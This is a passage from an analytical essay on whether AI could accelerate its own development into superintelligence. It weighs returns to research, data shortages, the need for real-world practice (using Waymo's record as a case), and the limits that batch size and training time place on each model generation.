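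Another reply, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that developers would use speed, scale and copying early on to make up for a weak algorithm. Progress would then be gradual, with useful but limited systems appearing well before superintelligent ones. Byrnes answers that something specific would have to keep those systems limited through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think what it would be. I don't find that very convincing as a forecast, because obstacles in a technology that doesn't exist yet are hard to foresee. Neural networks clearly looked relevant by 2012, when one won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and turning them into today's systems has taken far more than 30 person-years. Byrnes thinks this history is a poor guide, since much of the work went into dealing with language models' dependence on data and computation,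 which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

Byrnes also disagrees with Davidson about who would make the discovery. Davidson expects AI systems to do most of the searching, while Byrnes expects people to do it, with language models helping as search engines and code libraries already do.

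## Would a shortage of data stop AI from accelerating its own development?

Davidson expects AI systems to find a better way of learning during a software intelligence explosion. But at the start, before finding it, those systems would need as much data as today's do. If they ran short, AI research might never speed up enough to find a better way.

### How progress can speed itself up

METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives a practical reason for modelling this feedback. AI capabilities have grown quickly for five years, and anyone assessing the risks needs to know whether that growth will accelerate.

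Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start with a toy example. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers halve the computation an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The easy ideas have now been found, so the next halving takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling of the workforce takes 50% longer than the last.

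If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes about five weeks. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so in theory infinitely many would fit into eight months, though real progress would reach physical limits first. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before.

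Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times AI software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. They count a more capable system as well as a cheaper one, according to how much research it can do. One doubling of software then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as much research capacity is available to do that work, so the time needed changes by a factor of

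2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

If r is 1, the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. If r is 3, the factor is 0.63, so when the first doubling takes a month, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months, so progress can be very fast for a while even as it slows.

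These figures assume that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher does in ten. Eth and Davidson admit this is unrealistic and that allowing for duplicated work would bring every path closer to exponential growth.

Researchers estimate r from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson report central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning figure measures savings in data instead of computation, so it is some evidence that research on sample efficiency can yield increasing returns. All these estimates are uncertain, and the range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole, which allows for kinds of progress that these estimates miss, is between 1 and 4.

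### An early version of the objection

The argument that data would limit self-improvement predates today's language models. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) examined Bostrom's suggestion that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential when resistance stays constant (r = 1 in Eth and Davidson's terms) and linear when resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence (r = 1/2).

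Benthall then listed four ways a system could get better at prediction, which he regarded as part of any gain in intelligence: it could calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start with better assumptions or get better data. Once its calculations are perfectly accurate, they can't improve further, and its hardware limits its speed. He thought that a system couldn't intelligently improve its own starting assumptions, because they are by definition what it hasn't learned from data. That leaves better data, which a system can't collect without interacting with the world.

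Benthall showed that accuracy and speed have ceilings, but not that real systems are near them. An AI company can also improve its systems' inductive bias, the assumptions they start with, by training many designs and giving the next system the bias of the one that learns best. Benthall's point about data is harder to answer, but he didn't claim it was decisive, since the difficulty of getting data depends on a system's surroundings.

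### Which data could run short?

In his article for Forethought, Davidson divides data shortages into three kinds, a breakdown he credits to Herbie Bradley. A company short of *quantity* needs more examples like the ones it has. A company short of *quality* has examples of the right skill but needs ones that show it performed better. A company short of *coverage* has no examples of the skill at all. It might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how analysts built them.

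Davidson doesn't expect the amount of data to limit a software intelligence explosion much. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which he describes as getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment, so more experiments don't require more data.

This is convincing for improvements that save data, but some save only computation. If a new technique cut the computation needed to process each token by a factor of 100, a company would normally make the best use of that saving by training a network ten times larger on ten times as many tokens. The technique would be worth less if the extra tokens didn't exist. Most measurements of past software progress count savings in computation, so they don't show that AI's need for data will keep falling.

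Davidson is less confident about the period before the explosion, while people are still trying to build AI that can do AI research. There is plenty of code but few records of how good researchers decide what to try. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may need to create data for most parts of the research process. Reed told Transformer that AI research involves many skills that people learn through experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and that much of this knowledge exists only in their heads.

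Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that his work depends heavily on scarce experts. For example, he needs people who are very good at tricking AI systems with malicious instructions to design tasks that teach models to resist such tricks, and there are only a limited number of them. He warned that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

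A shortage at this stage would delay the start of the explosion. Davidson expects such gaps to be easier to fill once AI systems can do the research, because the company can watch its AI researchers at work and create tests and demonstrations for whatever they do badly. Human experts could help with this until fairly late in the process.

### Above the human level

AI companies increasingly pay for data close to the best that people can produce. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models to train its AI. The start-up Mechanize turns real software into practice tasks for AI. These methods draw on existing human skill, either directly from experts or from things people have built. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that companies can easily get this way.

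Above that ceiling, AI systems have to produce better examples than any they learned from. One way is to think for longer. Suppose a system normally takes a minute to design an experiment. It could spend five hours on each of a thousand designs, then train on them until it can reach the same standard in a minute. Another round of five-hour designs would start from that higher level. AlphaZero's training worked in a similar way.

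Davidson expects this to be harder than copying experts, because the long thinking takes up chips the company could have used for research. But he expects data quality to keep improving past the ceiling, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A programmer, for example, can write tests to check solutions to a task they couldn't complete themselves.

### Techniques without a textbook

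Davidson says a shortage of coverage could also slow the explosion. He dates its start to when a company's AI systems, working without people, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without AI. Together, the AI systems and researchers might do ten times as much thinking as the researchers alone. If thinking and computation contribute equally to software progress, Davidson roughly estimates that progress would be about three times as fast.

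Davidson expects those AI systems to learn less efficiently than people and to make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge. They would understand the transformer well because people have written a vast amount of text and code about it. If they invented a replacement, they would have no such material to learn from and might do worse research with it than people would. He calls the effort of overcoming this problem a *paradigm tax*.

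Adding a few papers about a new technique to the training data wouldn't help much, because AI systems learned about the transformer from a huge number of examples. To teach the new technique properly, AI systems would have to write a large and varied set of texts about it. A company could avoid this work by sticking to familiar techniques, but it would then miss some of the best improvements.

AI's disadvantage with new techniques should shrink as it learns to use data more efficiently, and could eventually become an advantage. People also start with little experience of a new technique, whereas thousands of copies of an AI system could practise it at the same time.

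### Constant and growing handicaps

Davidson mainly argues that these limits would slow every step of an intelligence explosion, but progress would still accelerate. A system that has just passed human level and its successors would all have to learn without human examples, so he expects them to face about the same handicap. In his illustration, it takes four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI and one more month to reach superintelligence. A constant handicap might lengthen those steps to six months and one and a half months.

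The arithmetic is easier to see with more steps. Suppose that the first takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 2 if every step is a doubling of software. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds

12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

If a handicap makes every step 50% longer, the total time still approaches a limit, 18 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 60 months, because each step takes 0.7 times as long as the last. If the handicap itself grows by 50% per step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, and the total time has no limit.

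| Handicap | First four steps, in months | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 | 40 months |
| 50% on every step | 18, 12.6, 8.8, 6.2 | 60 months |
| 50% from the third step onwards | 12, 8.4, 8.8, 6.2 | 50 months |
| Grows by 20% per step | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 | 75 months |
| Grows by 50% per step | 12, 12.6, 13.2, 13.9 | None |

Davidson is therefore right about a constant handicap. If the handicap begins partway through, one step can take longer than the one before it, as in the third row. Progress then speeds up again, so a single slow step wouldn't prove that the explosion had failed.

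In this example, acceleration ends once the handicap grows by more than about 43% per step. Just below that threshold, progress accelerates only slowly. If the handicap grew by 40% per step, each step would take 0.98 times as long as the last, and the total time would approach 50 years. So even if progress accelerates, superintelligence may not arrive quickly.

### Would the handicap grow?

Davidson's argument shows that every step above the human level loses the same help, but it leaves open how much work it takes to replace that help at each step. A good enough example might take five hours of thought at one level and a week at the next. Checking could also get slower if later improvements depend more on research judgement than on code.

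Later systems would also be better at making and checking data, which might offset the extra difficulty. An estimate of r from past research already includes some of that difficulty, because researchers were already using up the easiest improvements. For data to lower r below that estimate, the difficulty of getting it would have to grow faster than it did during the period the estimate covers.

A footnote in Forethought's article describes how r could even rise. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling, AI progress already includes a small extra slowdown each year, and that slowdown would end once data passed the ceiling. Davidson thinks the difficulty will more likely arrive fairly suddenly, when companies have to create better data instead of finding it.

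Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* claims that each further task is getting more expensive to solve. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argues that having experts cover every skill by hand would be extremely slow and expensive, and seems unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. But spending can also rise because companies have more money and want faster progress, even if each improvement costs no more than before.

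If a growing handicap were already severe, progress should have slowed as companies moved from web text to expert data. METR measures how long skilled people take to do the software and research tasks that AI systems complete half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this task length doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023. However, companies also used far more computation over the same period, and in the estimate the paper uses, better software accounts for only 46% of the growth. The trend alone therefore can't show how the cost of data changed.

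The evidence somewhat favours a constant or slowly growing handicap for coding and other work that computers can check. AI systems can already produce useful practice for such work, and the paradigm tax should shrink as they learn more efficiently. A growing handicap is more plausible for research judgement, where it can take a long time to learn whether a decision was good. Nobody has measured how fast either handicap grows. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a guess.

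### Reasons for a higher or lower r

David Rein and Herbie Bradley disagree about whether existing data could be enough for superintelligence, which also matters for r. If Rein is right that it could, AI researchers can make progress by finding better ways to use the data they have, without waiting for new data before each improvement. That favours a higher r. If Bradley is right that AI systems also need practice, each advance may require new experience as well as new ideas. That favours a lower r if the experience gets harder to obtain at every step.

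The value of r also depends on how much of past software progress came from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a 3.7-fold saving from newer recipes and a 12-fold saving from newer text. On the logarithmic scale that matters for r, the recipes account for only about a third of the combined saving. If text stopped improving and recipes kept improving at the same rate, an r of 2 would therefore fall to about 0.7. This is an extreme case, because AI systems could keep improving the text. The experiment also used small networks, and Millidge himself sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

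Other evidence suggests that algorithms contributed more. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We run out of data in 2028-2031* cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who traced a 6,930-fold saving in computation between 2012 and 2023 to specific algorithmic changes. An earlier estimate put the total saving at 22,000-fold, which leaves only about a factor of three for better data and everything else.

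But Tadepalli notes that, of the changes Gundlach and colleagues identified, those whose benefits depend on the scale of training produced a 2,700-fold saving. The rest produced only about a 2.6-fold saving in eleven years. With a fixed stock of chips, companies couldn't keep increasing the scale to get more from the scale-dependent changes. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the explosion is less threatened by a shortage of data but more threatened by a shortage of computation.

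Davidson accepts that the dependence on scale could halve r and might well prevent an explosion, though he counts it as a shortage of computation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for computation-heavy experiments one of the best objections to such an explosion. Shortages of data and computation overlap, because AI systems need chips to produce better data. Transformer cites guesses that companies already use about 20% of their computation to generate data. With a fixed number of chips, raising that share to 60% would halve the computation left for everything else.

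Earlier estimates of r may also be too low. Epoch AI reports that some are based on a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. Ho's guess of a tenfold fall would roughly double r if research effort grew at the same rate. Eth and Davidson add that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training and abilities that earlier systems lacked. They think each omission could plausibly double r, and their range of 1 to 4 already allows for both.

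### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, thinks that using a single r obscures an important difference between *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, the amount of work that a given amount of computation does on those tasks. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, but this follows from the usual model, in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one.

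An explosion in his model requires fast enough growth in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improved, there would be a great many AI workers, but they would still have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI couldn't. If only capability improved, the same amount of AI labour would be spread over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns parameter, and both parameters must exceed 1.

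For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and gets

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

These are continuous annual rates, so each year AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of computation as the year before, and leading companies have about 2.4 times as many researchers.

For capability, he uses METR's task lengths. From the distribution of lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the length AI can handle lets it take over about 60% of the research work still left to people. His formula is

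r_C = k × s × g_h ÷ ((1 − σ) × g_R).

The growth rate of the task length, g_h, is 1.93, and the share of that growth due to software, s, is 46%. The number k describes how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer, and is 1.31. The number σ measures how easily more output on one research task can make up for less on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The growth rate of research effort, g_R, is again 0.86. The result is about 3.5, which he reports as 3.45.

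| Returns parameter | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | n/a | n/a | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that reflect the published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. Only capability grew fast enough in another 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The data are noisy, and some of the growth rates come from different periods.

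The speed of efficiency progress makes the most difference. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's main source, based on the falling price of running openly available models, gives a rate of 1.17. Gundlach and colleagues' rate for improvements that don't depend on scale is 0.09. Used alone, these would put the efficiency return at about 1.4 and 0.1, so the answer depends almost entirely on which rate is used.

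The model leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training, and either requirement could prevent an explosion. It treats skill at choosing research directions only as greater efficiency, so it also leaves out an explosion driven by AI systems that choose them better than any person. And it assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it doesn't cover what would happen once AI did all the research. Including superhuman judgement or full automation would probably make an explosion more likely.

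A shortage of data isn't in the model either, but its main equation shows what one would do. The level of AI technology, A, grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where R is research effort, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The constant δ sets the overall speed. Neither returns parameter depends on δ, so a constant handicap, which lowers δ, can't turn an explosion into a fizzle. A handicap that grows with A acts like a larger β and lowers both returns.

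The further r is above 1, the faster the handicap can grow without ending the acceleration. By Eth and Davidson's formula, if r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the handicap would have to grow by more than 41% per doubling to end the acceleration. If r is only 1.07, each doubling takes 0.96 times as long, and growth of 5% per doubling is enough.

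## Can AI master real-world work without long practice in the world?

Suppose AI research does accelerate, and a company has a system far better than any person at improving AI. The system still wouldn't have run a hospital, negotiated a ceasefire or sold a machine part. To count as a superintelligence, it would have to far outdo the best people at nearly all the thinking such work requires. Reed argued in May 2026 that it couldn't learn to do this inside a data centre, however good its research became.

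### Why practice might be unavoidable

Reed claims that AI systems get good at what they have had a chance to practise. He sees little sign of a general intelligence that improves every skill at once. He notes that models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam were far from able to work as lawyers and kept losing at tic-tac-toe. He also points to Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building a practice task to fix a single weakness in a leading model. If reinforcement learning on such tasks improved models generally, Reed would have expected companies to demonstrate it by now.

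Reed next considers what people write down. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to do the work. For most other jobs, the surviving text consists of descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Aycock and colleagues' finding about Kalamang fits this, since the models learned from the grammar book's example sentences and hardly at all from its explanations. Commentary can still help, though, as when a medical student who has read about a disease needs fewer cases to recognise it because the reading has narrowed the possibilities.

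Reed then argues that greater sample efficiency can't fill the gap, because a learner that needs a thousand times less data than today's models still learns nothing from no data. That is true of a system that is never used outside the data centre. But a new employee also starts with no data on the job and gets it by working, and sample efficiency determines how long that takes. If an inefficient learner needs 100,000 hours of practice to learn a job and a person needs 500, the first needs 50 years of full-time work and the second about three months. So this step of the argument shows that AI has to practise in the workplace, but not that it needs long practice to become competent.

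Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a company could simulate the workplace instead. First, researchers in a data centre can't tell whether their systems are improving at work they can't observe. Second, the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises argued that no central planner could know in advance what millions of buyers and sellers reveal only through their choices, and a simulator would have to invent those choices. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes. He expects a system that has spent a year improving itself in isolation to do about as badly.

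### Uncollected data and data that doesn't exist

Reed makes two claims about missing data, and they have different consequences. The first is that some information exists but hasn't been collected. A technician in a chip factory adjusts a machine every day, and nobody films it or asks why, though cameras and interviews could capture much of this information. The second is that some information doesn't exist yet. Customers may not know whether they would pay for a product that nobody has ever offered, and there is no answer until someone puts the product on sale.

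The claim about data that doesn't exist is harder to answer, but it does less to rule out superintelligence. The best human founders don't have that data either. To surpass them, an AI system only has to guess better and notice sooner when it is wrong, and it can base its guesses on past launches, prices and complaints. Reed's point does rule out a system that comes out of a data centre with plans that need no correction.

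In a footnote crediting Herbie Bradley, Reed adds that jobs may change as companies adopt AI. Even a complete recording of this year's economy would then go out of date, and the remaining work would be whatever AI hadn't yet practised. People would face the same changes, but they can learn from a few examples. The outcome therefore again depends on how efficiently the AI learns.

### A thousand people with cameras

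Davidson agrees that AI systems would lack data for most jobs after a software intelligence explosion, because companies would have trained them mainly for AI research. He thinks the world could supply it quickly. In his article for Forethought, 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear cameras on their heads for four months. That gives

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 person-years

of experience per occupation, which he rounds to 300. For skills specific to one position, he expects the AI to shadow the person who holds it, as an apprentice would, which takes longer.

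Money wouldn't be the main obstacle. The US government classifies jobs into 867 detailed occupations, and four months is about 667 working hours. Paying every participant an extra $30 an hour (an invented rate) would cost about $17 billion. According to Transformer, AI companies already spend tens of billions on computation.

It is less clear whether the recordings would be enough. Three hundred person-years recorded in parallel over four months aren't the same as one long career, because some decisions, such as whom a manager appoints, take longer than that to show results. Companies could link the recordings to old personnel files and accounts, but only where those exist.

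A system also learns less from watching an expert than from trying the work itself. In 2010 the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed what happens when a system copies an expert and then makes a mistake. The mistake puts it in a situation the expert never got into, so no recording shows what to do next. In a job with 1,000 steps, a system that errs once in 10,000 steps gets an average of 0.1 steps wrong if it recovers immediately, but about 48 if it never recovers. The usual remedy is to let the system act while an expert corrects it, which means putting it to work.

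Reed made a related prediction to Transformer about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He thinks that even if every employee wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, gathering enough data to begin would take months. He expects the first attempt to fail, after which researchers would need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years to a takeoff. Transformer adds that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

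The lack of structure is a problem for current methods, but Davidson's plan doesn't use them. He assumes that the explosion has already produced a system that learns as efficiently as a person, and people learn from messy experience. Such a system would need far less than 333 person-years, but that amount may be far too little if his assumption is wrong.

### Would firms hand over their data?

Davidson is more worried that organisations would refuse to share their data. A company's records often contain what sets it apart from its competitors, and an AI system trained on them could end up working for those competitors. That is why the winning pitch for selling AI to businesses today, he writes, is "we will never train on your data".

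He offers two ways round the problem. An AI company could buy the data for more than the firm ever expected to earn, perhaps paying in its own shares, because the trained system would be useful across the economy. Or it could train a separate system that works only for the firm that supplied the data. He finds the second option more convincing, though such systems would learn more slowly because nobody would pool data from different firms.

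A footnote explains how the first option could fail even when everyone stands to gain. In its example, three companies supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company, now the scarce supplier, takes $4 of that. When all three sell, at least one gets no more than $3, so it would earn more by refusing to sell. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. An offer that lapsed unless all three accepted would weaken the temptation to refuse, because a company that did so would still earn only $1.

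Firms might also distrust the AI company, employees might resist training their own replacements, and managers might be slow. Davidson expects privacy law to cause some delay in heavily regulated industries, but he notes that companies already let cloud providers process sensitive data. In competitive industries, he thinks a firm that adopts AI would put so much pressure on its rivals that few could refuse to do the same. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in those industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

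That guess depends on the explosion happening, the efficient learner being built and the deals being made. It also leaves out industries where competition is weak, such as public administration and much of health care. Reed draws the opposite lesson, that owners of data from real operations have more bargaining power than they realise, and he mentions Ukraine as a country already using the power its war data gives it. He also suggests that AI companies might avoid negotiation by entering industries themselves, one after another. They could get the data by building factories and filming the workers, but only as fast as they could build and run the factories.

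### What self-driving cars needed from the road

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists cited by Transformer, compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Both can improve through practice, but AlphaZero needed hours and the cars have needed decades, because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning on the road.

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, began as a Google project in 2009, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It took about fourteen years to cover its first million miles with nobody at the wheel, a total it announced in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). The total then grew much faster, reaching 7.14 million miles by the end of October 2023 (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*) and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 (Waymo Safety Impact page).

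Waymo's driving system has had far more practice in simulation than on the road. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million driverless miles on the road and billions in simulation. It also announced a new simulator, built on a Google DeepMind model trained on an enormous range of videos. A simulator trained only on a company's own drives can show little that its cars haven't met, but this one can produce a tornado, an elephant or a flooded street, with matching camera and laser sensor data. Engineers can also replay a real drive and see what would have happened if the car had behaved differently. In a post that August, Waymo (2026) explained that the simulated traffic reacts to the car, which allows reinforcement learning, and that nobody could find every rare event on the road.

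Waymo's cars still ran into problems on real roads. In May 2026, three months after publishing its simulated flood scene, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The simulated water may have been unrealistic, or training may have given floods too little weight. Either way, Waymo's ability to simulate floods didn't mean its cars had learned to handle them. In December 2025, Waymo had also recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some of them passed school buses with flashing red lights.

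Construction zones were an even more persistent problem. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere and that the state wants proof of a fix before it lifts the ban.

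It is also hard for outsiders to check how realistic a simulator is. Waabi, another self-driving company, claims that its simulator is 99.7% realistic, meaning that its software drives almost the same way in simulation and on the road. The figure comes from Waabi's own test, and Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish comparable figures.

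Waymo has kept growing despite this. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways. A system can evidently be much safer than the average driver on most roads and still mishandle a situation that a learner would recognise.

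The record is a good example for Reed, because driving on real roads revealed which problems the system had to solve and also gave it practice. It also shows how much Davidson's timetable depends on AI that learns better than today's. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 13.6 million hours of driving, some 20 times as much as Davidson's 333 person-years of recorded work. With today's learning methods, that still hasn't been enough for construction zones, but a person who mistakenly drove into one in May would probably not do it again in November. Seventeen years does overstate how long a modern system would need, since the project began before deep learning took off, with separate models for tasks such as spotting pedestrians.

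### Data that money can hurry, and data it can't

Learning to drive and proving that a car is safe also require different amounts of data. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as people. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so the answer was

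−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

Even a brilliant learner can't reduce the 275 million miles by learning faster, though a bigger fleet can drive them sooner. At the 4 million miles a week Waymo has reported, they would take about 16 months, and with ten times as many cars they would take about seven weeks.

Some experiments take a minimum amount of time, however much money is spent on them. For example, an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, according to Transformer. Both sides of the data dispute mostly accept that such delays exist, as does Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who is otherwise among the optimists.

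The minimum is firmer for some questions than for others. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate of people in their late seventies by a tenth, and about 4% of them would otherwise die each year. A trial needs roughly 2,800 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, which takes eight or nine years with 10,000 participants and about a year and a half with 50,000. More participants save time here, provided the drug works soon after people start taking it. But if the drug has to be taken from the age of 30 to add years at 85, a million volunteers would give a more precise answer than a thousand, but no sooner. Researchers could look for early signs in the blood, but to be sure those signs predict a longer life, someone has to follow people long enough to see whether they live longer.

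How much these delays matter depends on the kind of superintelligence. A system that is superhuman only at AI research needs neither filmed workplaces nor drug trials. One that far exceeds the best people across most occupations needs access to those occupations. It might get that access within a year if it learns as Davidson hopes, or over many years if it learns as Waymo's cars have. A 60-year trial would delay the medicine but not superintelligence, because the best human biologists don't have the result either. In the meantime, a system could surpass them by designing better trials and making better guesses.

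Slow results could still limit how quickly AI learns skills that people learn from such results, such as running a company over several decades. But human executives have only one career in which to learn this, and much of what they know comes from companies that succeeded or failed before they started. An AI system could study the surviving records of thousands of those companies without waiting decades for results from new ones, although many of the records are commentary, as Reed would point out.

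## How short can the cycle from one AI generation to the next become?

Even a company with all the data it needed would have to wait while each new system trained. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading model takes about three months, and that one to two years pass between one such model and the next. Most of that gap is spent on other work, mainly research, which AI might do much faster. Training would then take up a growing share of each cycle. If a cycle consisted of 15 months of research followed by three of training, making the research ten times faster would cut it from 18 months to four and a half. In practice the two overlap, because researchers keep working while a model trains.

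### Why adding chips stops helping

Each update to a network's parameters starts from the result of the last. A company can use more chips by enlarging the batch, so that each update averages over more examples. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) explained why this stops helping beyond the critical batch size. The critical batch size also limits how much a million copies of a model can learn at once.

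Each example suggests a slightly different change to the parameters, and much of the difference is noise. Averaging cancels the noise, so a larger batch gives a more reliable direction and allows a bigger step. Once the average is accurate, more examples barely improve it. In the simplest version of the theory, the turning point comes at about

B = (variance of the suggested changes) ÷ (size of their average)²

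examples. For the tasks the researchers studied, it ranged from tens of thousands of pictures in image recognition to millions of moments of play in the video game Dota 2. It rises during training, because a better network has less left to correct and the average change shrinks relative to the noise.

The formula that applies to copies pooling their experience also implies that training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of updates. Getting within 1% of that minimum takes 101 times the minimum number of examples.

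Later measurements put the turning point much higher. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training copies of partly trained language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, at different batch sizes to find the largest batch that did no harm over the next 2 billion tokens. This critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. The usual shortcut, which estimates the critical size from the noise, gave answers several orders of magnitude too low. The researchers then started with small batches and doubled the batch size twice during training, which trained the smaller model slightly better than before with 43% fewer updates.

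The critical size seems to depend mainly on how much data a model trains on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024,

B = 22.9 × D^0.47,

where B is the critical batch in tokens and D is the number of training tokens. For 20 trillion tokens, that gives batches of about 41 million tokens and some 490,000 successive updates, if the rule holds for runs over 100 times larger than the ones in that paper. Ten times the data would need about 3.4 times as many updates. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy hardly depends on the size of the model but does depend on the amount of data.

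A better training procedure could make larger batches useful. According to *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026), a theoretical analysis, the critical batch size also depends on how the procedure carries over part of each update into the next.

### How fast can an update be?

Updates also take time in themselves. To compute one, the chips have to work through the network's layers in order and then back again, passing results to one another along the way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, allowed 9 microseconds for each step, to cover the calculation and the journey between chips. A network with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 such steps, so an update can't take less than

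400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds,

however many chips share the work.

At that speed, 490,000 updates would take half an hour. With batches of 4 million tokens, the size Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, training on 20 trillion tokens would take 5 million updates and five hours. So training takes months mainly because companies choose models that keep all their chips busy for that long, not because of these delays. During a software intelligence explosion, with no extra chips, a company that wanted a shorter run would have to do less computation in it.

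The delays would matter for much larger runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month run on H100 chips, a leading type when they wrote, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data once the run exceeded about 2 × 10^28 operations. Beyond about 2 × 10^31, the run couldn't finish in three months. Money would probably run out before that point, since they estimate that even 10^30 operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

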